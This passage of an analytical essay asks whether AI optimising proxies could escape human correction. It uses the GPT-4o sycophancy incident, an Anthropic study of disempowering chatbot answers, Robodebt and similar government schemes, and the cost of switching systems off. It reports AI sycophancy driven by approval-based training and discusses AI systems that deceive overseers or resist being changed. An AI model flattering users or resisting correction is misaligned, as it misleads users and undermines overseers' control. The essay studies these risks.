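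OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated April 29, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated May 2, gave more detail. The update had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

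Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI was therefore checking the model partly against the same kind of approval it had just trained the model to win, and a sycophantic model should do well on that kind of test. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it.

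Some of the experienced OpenAI staff who talk to each new model and judge how it behaves said beforehand that this one felt slightly off. The company went with the favourable numbers over their impressions, and in its second account it called this the wrong decision. This was a small example of Clarke's unequal argument, in which one side has measurements and the other has a vague unease, but here everyone learned within days that the unease was justified.

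After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It doesn't specify which of these was decisive, so the thumbs data may have contributed. But users were also complaining in public, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up". Willison's blog post about the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the fault a big story and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it. So about three days after the release began, people could see the fault from evidence that didn't depend on the thumbs data.

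This was an easy case because the flattery was blatant and users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI also still had the old version and had little to gain from defending the new one. If a model became slightly more flattering with every update for two years, users would have no sudden change to complain about, and A/B tests might favour each step.

### Conversations that users rated highly

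Some flattered users never realize anything is wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, and David Duvenaud is a co-author.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because it is rarely clear from a transcript what someone values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. The potential would be severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the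 stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic put severe potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements at 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions at 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence of actual harm, and found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, and signs of actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. Typically, someone had sent a relative or a romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret such a message won't go back to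 tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, so a company that looked only at ratings would conclude that they were satisfied.

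The ratings can conceal this harm, but that doesn't mean they cause it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They had a Claude model write 3,600 test conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to do so. Then they generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick the best one. This hardly changed the share of disempowering answers, so the model neither filtered them out nor strongly favored them. People who rate conversations also aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply.

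In this case, researchers noticed the problem, most prominently at Anthropic itself, using software that summarized transcripts without showing them any individual's conversation. In the rated sample, the share of worrying conversations had risen over the year, most sharply around June 2025, and the study appeared in January 2026. If the rise was real, that is a delay of roughly half a year, but the rise may partly reflect changes in who gives feedback, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal troubles. The transcripts are independent of the thumbs button but not of Anthropic, which controls access to them. Claude did the grading, so it might have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. The users with false beliefs provided little warning, because most of them went on believing.

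### Whether software is harder to inspect than people

Clarke argues that human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, meaning that people can work out why an institution acts as it does. Those who tamper with a measure are therefore likely to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat in New York. Machine learning systems are hard to interpret, so it may be harder to catch them interfering with a measurement.

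Shah objected in the comments that such systems are "way more interpretable than humans". Another commenter, Ofer, took him to mean that researchers can study the inside of a neural network more easily than the inside of a brain. Shah thought that replacing individual people with AI shouldn't make tampering much harder to catch. He thought a single system that replaced an entire institution would probably be less interpretable than the institution, but that Christiano's story was closer to AI replacing individuals.

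Ofer answered that it is easier to understand why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post, especially if people can question that editor or ask others. Replacing even one person with an algorithm could therefore make each decision harder to explain. He also worried about AI systems that interact with one another, such as one advising a chief executive and another advising the regulator. Shah thought it unlikely that people would be unable to follow these interactions, because developers will probably train such systems to communicate in ordinary language. Ofer doubted that systems trained this way could compete with ones optimized directly for profit or users' time.

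Clarke conceded that he had been thinking of whole institutions and that Christiano's story is closer to the replacement of individuals, but said an institution made of AI systems might not resemble a human one. People start at the bottom and earn trust as they learn, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. Shah agreed that the result might be harder to understand. He offered one argument that society would stay about as interpretable as it is now, which was that AI systems of roughly human ability would still have to divide their work into separate parts, but he called this "not a particularly strong argument".

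The cases support each side, though mostly for reasons neither gave. The New York police's manipulation of crime reports came out because falsifying them by hand takes a lot of people, and some of them talked. Nobody discovered it by understanding how an officer's mind works. Ofer's method of asking the people responsible also did badly, because the department answered that downgrading hardly ever happened. If software classified the reports, it could make the same errors, and there would be nobody at a roll call to record. This supports Clarke's conclusion even if Shah is right about brains and neural networks.

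Chatbot conversations leave a written record, so Sharma and colleagues could survey 1.5 million of them from a single week. Nobody could do that with what police officers tell robbery victims. Because a company gives the same model to everyone, millions of people can also encounter a fault at once, as they did with GPT-4o. Both points support Shah's position, although nobody needed to look inside the network in either case. But the record belongs to the company, so a user who suspects a chatbot can check only his own conversations unless the company lets him see more or a court orders it to. A police officer who suspected his superiors could make his own tapes.

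## Whether the harm can be reversed

When OpenAI saw that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it restored the previous version in about a day. The rollback would not have helped a user who had already quit a job on the model's advice. It also left in place much of what caused the sycophancy, since OpenAI still competes for users and users still enjoy approval.

Reversing the harm in such a case can mean stopping the system to prevent new damage, repairing the damage already done, or changing whatever led people to build the system so that they don't build another. A government can do one of these without the others. For example, it can stop sending wrongful bills but keep the money it has collected, or it can refund everybody and start a similar scheme five years later.

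A harm is reversible to the extent that people can still return to the earlier state, or reach one as good. The degree of reversibility also depends on how long this takes and how much it costs. A tax office that wrongly takes €500 from someone can return it the next week at almost no cost. If it returns the money with interest after ten years, it has reversed the charge but may not have reversed an eviction that followed. Compensation can count as repair if it leaves the person as well off as before, but someone has to decide how much money is as good as a lost home, and people may dispute the amount.

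An irreversible harm, even a death, is not a loss of control if people can still stop the system that caused it. Such harms threaten control when they weaken people's ability to correct the system, for instance by leaving victims too poor or too frightened to complain.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a fairly exact argument for being careful with irreversible steps. It goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which is about whether to develop wild land.

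Suppose a town can flood a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir is worth £10 million if the town builds it now and £8 million if it builds next year. The untouched valley is worth either nothing or £16 million, with equal odds, and a survey will show which within a year. If the town compares only averages, it builds now, because £10 million is more than the valley's average value of £8 million. But waiting for the survey is worth £12 million on average, because the town can then build a reservoir worth £8 million if the valley is worthless and keep the valley if it is worth £16 million.

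Waiting is worth an extra £2 million because the town can still build later, but can't get its valley back once it has built. The calculation gives no weight to a dislike of risk. The OECD calls the underlying quantity quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting gains nothing unless there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Even then, it can lose more than it gains. If next year's reservoir were worth only £3 million, the average from waiting would fall to £9.5 million, and the town should build now.

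Arrow and Fisher's argument is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some conclusions need to be modified when people can choose how much to develop. Decisions about software often allow this kind of choice, since an agency can try a program on a few hundred people first, and a small trial produces information that waiting alone might not.

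The argument applies well to debt collection. A government that doubts whether a debt is lawful can send the letter next year instead, losing only a year's use of the money, but it can't undo the effects of a letter it has already sent. So even moderate doubts are a good reason to pause, provided that somebody is trying to resolve them.

### Three systems that governments ran

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then applied a formula that kept the rankings but largely discarded the proposed grades, except in small classes. The formula calculated how many of each grade a school should get from its recent results, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned those grades in rank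 order. If hardly anyone at a school had recently got the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil was unlikely to get it, however good she was.

When the A-level results (which largely decide university entry) came out on August 13, almost 40 per cent of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual dropped the formula. Each pupil got the teacher's grade, or the formula's if that was higher.

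The proxy in this case was the similarity of national results to those of earlier years, which ministers had told Ofqual to maintain. The formula achieved this but was unfair to many individuals. Ofqual had also chosen it from several candidates by checking how well they reproduced past results. But the formula was then fixed and ran once, with no further search for a better score, so this was at most a weak example of proxy optimization.

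Australia's Robodebt scheme was used to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year, so the scheme divided each person's annual income evenly across the fortnights. A student might earn nothing for six months while claiming benefits, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the next six. Her average would be A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The scheme would treat her as having concealed A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights and bill her for the benefits.

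This was a crude rule. No program learned anything, and nobody was trying to push averaged income up or down. If anyone optimized a proxy in Australia, it was the institution, which had a savings target. The scheme belonged to a package that was supposed to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. An institution with such a target has an obvious reason to favor a method that produces large debts cheaply, and little reason to check those debts.

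In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority paid parents a subsidy in advance and later demanded it back. Under the rule then in force, a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs could owe the entire year's subsidy. Software scored applications for risk and passed the highest-scoring ones to staff. For years, it counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government's current criteria for recognising victims indicate what often happened next. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch finance ministry, lists benefits stopped without an individual assessment, excessive demands for documents, "zero tolerance" investigations, failures to ask for missing papers, and cuts for the slightest irregularity.

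In the Dutch case, the risk score was a proxy that the software had learned from earlier cases, which makes this system the closest of these to modern machine learning. But the score only selected people for scrutiny. They were ruined by an all-or-nothing rule that people had written and that judges upheld for years.

| | England's exam formula | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
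| Start | Spring 2020, with results on August 13 | July 2015 | All-or-nothing rule from the mid-2000s, harsher fraud checks from 2013 |
| First public warning | July 2020, from a committee of MPs | 2016, with heavy criticism by the end of the year | August 2017, from the national ombudsman |
| Official admission | August 17, 2020, with an apology | November 2019, when the government gave up debts based solely on averaging; apology in June 2020 | November 2019, when a government-appointed committee found institutional bias |
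| Switch-off | August 17, 2020 | November 2019 | October 2019, when the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading |
| Repair | Teachers' grades within days; some university places lost or delayed | Debts cut to zero from 2020; a further A$475 million agreed in September 2025, subject to court approval | 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025; thousands of further claims open in October 2026 |

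### How far repair has got

England corrected the grades quickly, but this didn't restore the earlier state. Teachers had graded generously, so the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, and Ofqual brought it back to roughly its old level only in 2023. Some pupils had already lost their university places when the government changed its mind, and they had to wait a year. But most pupils whose grades rose did at least as well as they would have under a fairer formula.

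Robodebt involved far more money. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. A later government's statement, Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims. A 2020 settlement consisted of over A$720 million for debts that the government had claimed unlawfully, A$400 million for other unlawful demands, and A$112 million to compensate the victims. Another A$475 million came after an official inquiry uncovered new evidence and the plaintiffs went back to court. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which seems to include debts that the government cancelled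 without collecting them.

Refunding money is easier than reversing the other harms. The inquiry, a royal commission, also found that Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides. SBS reported that the commission's head, Catherine Holmes, thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and recommended higher welfare payments instead. One welfare group answered that victims still needed compensation. Both positions are understandable, because higher payments would help poor people in general, including many whom Robodebt never affected, but would give nothing to a victim who had since found a good job.

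The Dutch government tried to assess every victim individually. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, counts 69,577 applicants by December 31, 2025. Recognised victims get at least €30,000, which includes a quarter of their original loss for material damage and €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted. The average is about €40,400. The total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to written answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

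Even this first stage took about five years, and a fast version of it worked badly. About 14,740 parents whom a quick initial test had failed to recognise turned out to be victims when officials looked more closely. That is a third of all the victims. There may also be errors in the other direction. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, called this incorrect and incomplete. She said the postal records could show that the authority had sent a standard letter, but not how a parent had responded. The only way to find out would be to reassess everyone, and she refuses to do that to parents who have been promised certainty. (Palmen knows the affair from the inside: in 2017, as a lawyer at the benefits office, she wrote a memo warning that it was acting unlawfully.)

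Parents who lost a house, a job or their health because of the affair can claim more, and over 20,000 had done so by June 2026. In March about 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government asked them to switch to simpler routes based largely on fixed amounts. It wants to finish by the end of 2027, but the foundation that runs the more popular route closes about 300 claims a month and would need to close at least 675, as Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports. In July the foundation had about 7,250 claims on hand, which alone would take two years at its current rate. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports the government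 is expected to miss its target.

The monthly figure is itself a proxy for helping parents, and officials could raise it by pressing people to accept poor offers. There is no evidence that they are doing so. But Christiano predicted that repair work would come to depend on measurable targets, and this target arose without any AI.

Some of the harm also reached people whom the repair scheme had not treated as direct victims. Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes a case in which the tax authority had reclaimed large sums from a mother for eight separate years. Her children argued that the family's money troubles still affected their lives. A court in The Hague held the state liable to them as well, though it called the case exceptional. Court-ordered payments cannot undo a childhood spent in serious financial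 need.

### Correction, but slowly

Those who trust institutions to correct themselves can point out that governments or courts stopped all three systems by ordinary means. Protests were enough in England. In Australia it took a lawsuit, and voters then elected a party that had promised a royal commission. Nobody had to invent a new kind of oversight, and no one needed to understand an inscrutable program, because the objection to averaging can be explained in a few sentences.

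The timeline of the Robodebt Scheme lends some support to worries about slow correction. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept sending letters until November 2019. Meanwhile, officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, according to evidence reported by The New Daily (2023). Under Arrow and Fisher's argument, the government should have paused the scheme while those doubts remained, which it could easily have done.

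Clarke says people would probably have been more willing to act together against climate change if its effects had arrived faster. Faster change makes people more likely to notice a problem but less likely to be able to fix it in time. In England, the problem was easy to notice because hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning and could compare them by lunchtime. Robodebt's letters went out over several years, and recipients often had no way of knowing that strangers had received the same kind of false bill. A gradual harm gives institutions more time to respond, but they may also take longer to start.

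Pressure on the institutions repairing the harm can also fail. Dutch parents can ask a court to impose a penalty when the authority misses a deadline, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these penalties were no longer an effective incentive. Palmen agreed that the system had been unable to handle so many victims in time and had therefore not complied with the law. This is a clear failure of correction at a higher level, though parliament was still questioning her about it in October.

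Removing the pressure has gone least well, or is at least the hardest to verify. England's case was the simplest, because the cancelled exams came back. When the government cancelled them again in 2021, it relied on teachers' judgement rather than a formula. In Australia, Holmes wrote that preventing another Robodebt would "depend on the will of the government of the day". Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her remarks. She also said that the evidence showed very little welfare fraud, that ministers had for years given the opposite impression, and that anti-welfare rhetoric was "easy populism" found on both sides of politics. A court ruling against income averaging doesn't stop politicians from benefiting when they campaign against welfare cheats. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits affair in January 2021, and two months later the prime minister's party again won the most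 seats, though voters also had the pandemic to consider.

*Accountability and justice* also says that Robodebt made many people less willing to engage with government services and trust them, a harm that bears more directly on control. People who stop dealing with an agency, like the residents who no longer complain to their police, also stop telling it about its mistakes. The damage evidently didn't prevent the lawsuit or the inquiry. A longer series of such schemes could do more damage, but three cases from three countries can't show whether it would.

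### Why a world run on proxies should stay that way

All of these systems ended, and Christiano's story requires some that don't. This is the gap that Clarke set out to fill in 2020. He granted that AI systems might pursue bad proxies across the economy, and asked why people should be unable to change course once they saw the result. He proposed five mechanisms:

- **Short-term incentives and collective action:** an organisation that gives up its AI system alone falls behind those that keep theirs.
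- **Regulatory capture:** influential people who profit from the systems use their money and connections to block restrictions.
- **Genuine ambiguity:** people disagree in good faith about whether the systems are doing harm.
- **Dependency and deskilling:** society comes to need the systems and loses the skills to replace them.
- **Opposition to taking back influence:** the systems themselves deceive people or resist being changed, because a change would lower their scores.

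Clarke doesn't give these equal weight. He uses dependency and opposition to explain how a delay could become permanent, and Shah also considers them the main reasons to expect a lock-in. The other three help explain why people let matters go so far. This division fits the public cases fairly well. Robodebt lasted for years because its owners benefited from it and ignored objections. But welfare recipients didn't depend on the false bills, and a program that only divided income by 26 couldn't resist being shut down. The cases therefore support Clarke's account of delay but don't test his account of permanence.

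Clarke also admits he doesn't know how bad the permanent world would be. At one extreme, humans become so much weaker than AI systems that they slowly die out. In another version, humans no longer get sick or age, but they spend their lives in addictive virtual realities, with no real freedom or understanding. In milder versions, people lead fairly worthwhile lives and keep some influence, but humanity never achieves most of what it could have. He thinks Christiano had something fairly mild in mind.

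In the mild versions, it is hard to test reversibility by checking whether people can return to an earlier state. They may be better off than they were in 2020 and have no earlier state they would want to return to, but they have lost the ability to reach a better one. If that loss is permanent, they have lost control, even though comparing living standards before and after would not show it.

Clarke uses climate change as one of his precedents, but he points out that its lasting damage comes from physical changes to the climate. Companies kept burning fossil fuels because of competition, lobbying and doubts about the science, all of which are on his list. But even if every government agreed tomorrow to stop emissions, the ice that had already melted would not return. A society that wants to take its courts or police back from AI systems faces no comparable physical barrier. A permanent lock-in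 would therefore need social or technical causes, such as a shortage of trained judges or software that blocks humans from taking back control. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why those causes would persist even after most people wanted them gone.

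## What it costs to switch a system off

One such cause could be what people would lose by stopping the system, its switch-off cost. A hospital's scheduling software may shut down the moment the director presses a button, but she may never press it because the next morning nobody would know which patients to expect. If the switch-off cost is high enough, a system can run indefinitely even though it obeys every command to stop.

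### How dependence builds up

Clarke uses electricity to illustrate dependence. If researchers published evidence that using electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been, he expects that people would look for ways to modify the network and try to undermine the research, but probably wouldn't give electricity up. Even if society didn't collapse without electricity, it would become less stable, countries would trust each other less, and war would become more likely. Giving up electricity could therefore be dangerous even if the researchers were right.

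Deskilling makes it even harder to go back. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, society would probably save money by closing most of its medical and law schools. A later generation that wanted human doctors again would first have to find people able to teach them.

Clarke cites farming as a historical precedent. It arguably made people less healthy than hunting and gathering had, though researchers dispute this. Farming fed more people per acre, so after a few generations a community had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably forgotten some of the skills. Farms still needed farmers, but Clarke thinks dependence on AI could go further, because for the first time the economy might run without most people.

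Futerman expects that back-ups will stop being good enough as the world grows more complex, even if every AI system shuts down when asked. For example, the hospital might treat 100 patients a day with a paper system and 300 with software. If it went back to paper, 200 patients a day would go without treatment, even if the staff remembered the paper system perfectly.

He also expects dependence to change what people want. Those who profit from a system at first oppose a shutdown because they would immediately lose too much. Later they may come to value keeping the system running for its own sake, and defend it even when it does far more harm than before. They can also emphasize the uncertainty about how dangerous a shutdown would be, so that people never agree to try one.

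### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people tend to act too late. While a technology is new, they can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they find out, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose that stopping a system always prevents 100 units of future harm. Stopping it at the start would itself cause 20 units of harm, and this figure grows by 30 per cent with each year of delay.

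| Year | Switch-off cost | Net gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 57 | 43 |
| 6 | 97 | 3 |
| 7 | 125 | −25 |
| 8 | 163 | −63 |

People will stop the system if they notice the harm in year 4, but not if they notice it in year 8. Delaying after they notice has the same effect as noticing late. Australia's government kept Robodebt going for about three years after the scheme came under heavy criticism. If people notice the harm in year 4 but argue about it for three years, a gain of 43 units turns into a loss of 25.

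This can happen without anyone making a mistake. If people in year 0 see only a 10 per cent chance that the harm is real, they would lose 20 units by stopping and prevent 10 units of harm on average, so they sensibly carry on. By year 8 they know the harm is real, but they would lose 163 units by stopping and prevent 100 units of harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the harm stays constant. If the harm also grew by 30 per cent a year, it would always be five times the switch-off cost, and stopping would be worthwhile in any year. A system that spreads through an economy will often do more damage as it becomes harder to remove, and switching it off stops being worthwhile only if the switch-off cost grows faster than the damage.

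Refusing to stop the system in year 8 is certainly reasonable, because stopping it would cost 163 units, more than the harm it would prevent. Whether the refusal also shows a loss of control depends on whether people could bear that cost, since control as defined earlier requires that people can change an outcome at a bearable cost. People can often bear a cost even when doing so isn't worthwhile. A society with resources of 10,000 units could stop the system in year 8, and would do so if it discovered that the true harm was 500 units. A society with only 150 units couldn't stop it however bad the harm became, and would have lost control if its position never improved.

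One objection is that the richer society is only better off for now, since at 30 per cent a year the switch-off cost would pass 10,000 units before year 24. But few costs grow at that rate for so long, and the society might grow too. A better objection is that nobody chose the outcome. People in year 8 live with 100 units of harm that their predecessors could have prevented for 57, and those who were children in year 4 had no say. They have good reason to complain, but they have lost control only if they have no way to bring the switch-off cost back down.

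### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, with very different results. On August 7, 2025, it introduced GPT-5 and took away most users' access to GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update it had withdrawn in April. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI learned from the removal itself that it had misjudged the effect of switching the model off. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that he announced the model's return the following Tuesday.

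*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts from the nine days around GPT-4o's removal. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work, and 27 per cent described attachment to it as a companion. One user with a creative business called the loss without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all used the protest's hashtag, and all were written for an audience, so the percentages can't show how common dependence was among ordinary users.

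Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had removed the model. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest, though the data show only a correlation between the two. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines a much larger set of roughly 57,000 posts and finds that users also discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready. A company can improve all of these without keeping the old model.

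The attachment is more worrying, because the approval a company trains a model to win may later make the model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. GPT-4o didn't have to resist anything for this to happen, because protesters persuaded the company that controlled its off switch. Futerman lists emotional bonds among the reasons the people in charge of an AI system might themselves give up their off switch, because shutting it down would feel like killing it.

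On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, and that its newer models now let people adjust the chatbot's warmth. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people. They protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Some tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's paid developer interface, where it was still available.

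The switch-off cost therefore fell between August and February, whereas in the example it only rises. OpenAI lowered it by offering a substitute and giving people time to move. However, most users who left GPT-4o moved to another OpenAI model, so the lower cost applies only to removing one version of the chatbot. It doesn't show what people would lose if they had to do without chatbots altogether.

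### Work without a chatbot

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, about four months after its launch. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output within a short period. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests may be because the tool had been holding them back.

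People now use language models for much more of their work. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students and young professionals, to avoid the models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off tasks, settled for worse writing and underestimated how long their work would take. One junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student who had never done her coding tasks without ChatGPT said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. But participants also understood their work better and felt prouder of it, and two found that other people could be more helpful than the models.

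The researchers recruited the ten participants because they depended on the tools, so the results can't show how dependent workers are in general. The participants also knew they would get the tools back in four days, so they could wait. A permanent withdrawal would have forced them to learn the missing skills or give up the work, which might have been more disruptive at first and less so later. Oh and colleagues themselves caution against treating the difficulties as lost skill, since people had arranged their work around instant help and would need time to rearrange it. The Italian and Korean results are consistent with switching systems off becoming more disruptive over time, but they measure such different things that nobody could calculate a rate of increase from them.

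Outages are unplanned tests of what happens when a system is switched off. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Oh and colleagues cite news reports about how heavily workers had come to rely on ChatGPT. An outage is a rather poor guide to a planned shutdown, though. The lack of warning makes it more disruptive, but people expect it to end soon, so they don't need to find a replacement.

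### Whether doctors lose their skills

Medicine has better measurements of skill. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In their main analysis, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after.

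The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate on days without AI was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. A clinic that tested the software by turning it off for a day would conclude that it helps, because detection would fall by about three points. But the test wouldn't show that the doctors may have done at least as well before they had the software, when the rate was 28.4 per cent. (The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be chance.) Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overestimated the benefits of such software for this reason. If so, the apparent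 loss from switching a system off includes damage that the system itself has done.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the clinics. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those initial rates were partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

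A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of examinations before, 31.5 per cent with AI and 30.0 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change among either experienced or inexperienced doctors.

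Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone, in which case removing it would cause a temporary dip in detection. But their trial could have missed a modest loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14). By then, the group had been in the study for almost two years on average, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a decline.

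All of these doctors had learned to work unaided before they got the software. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, defines deskilling as the loss of "previously acquired clinical competencies". Clarke's closed medical schools would cause a different problem, because people who never learned a skill can't recover it. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study can show what happens to doctors who train with AI from their first day, or to a hospital once all the doctors who learned to work without it have retired.

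### Fallbacks and gradual replacement

People can do a good deal to limit the disruption from switching a system off. A hospital can rehearse working on paper, employ more staff than it needs on an ordinary day, and replace its software one department at a time. Collingridge drew a similar lesson from his dilemma. He argued that since people can't foresee most of a technology's effects, they should prefer technologies they can still correct easily once the effects are known.

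In the numerical example, suppose that a fallback costs 1 unit a year and slows the annual growth of the switch-off cost from 30 to 10 per cent. In year 8 people learn whether the harm is real. Stopping then costs 43 units instead of 163, so if the harm is real they gain 57, before subtracting the 8 spent on the fallback. The best choice depends on how likely they thought the harm was at the start. Below 14 per cent, the fallback costs more than it is worth on average. Above 28 per cent, it is better to stop the system at once for 20 units. Between those figures, the fallback is best. It therefore suits people who moderately suspect that something is wrong, and most people may not suspect even that much when a technology is new.

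Critics can also object that being very disruptive to switch off doesn't distinguish AI from electricity or money, which hardly anyone thinks have escaped human control. A country that can't do without electricity can replace its coal plants with wind farms without interrupting the supply. In 2002 twelve European countries replaced their notes and coins with the euro, and people could use money throughout the change. Clarke expects people to try modifying the network first, which is also a form of correction.

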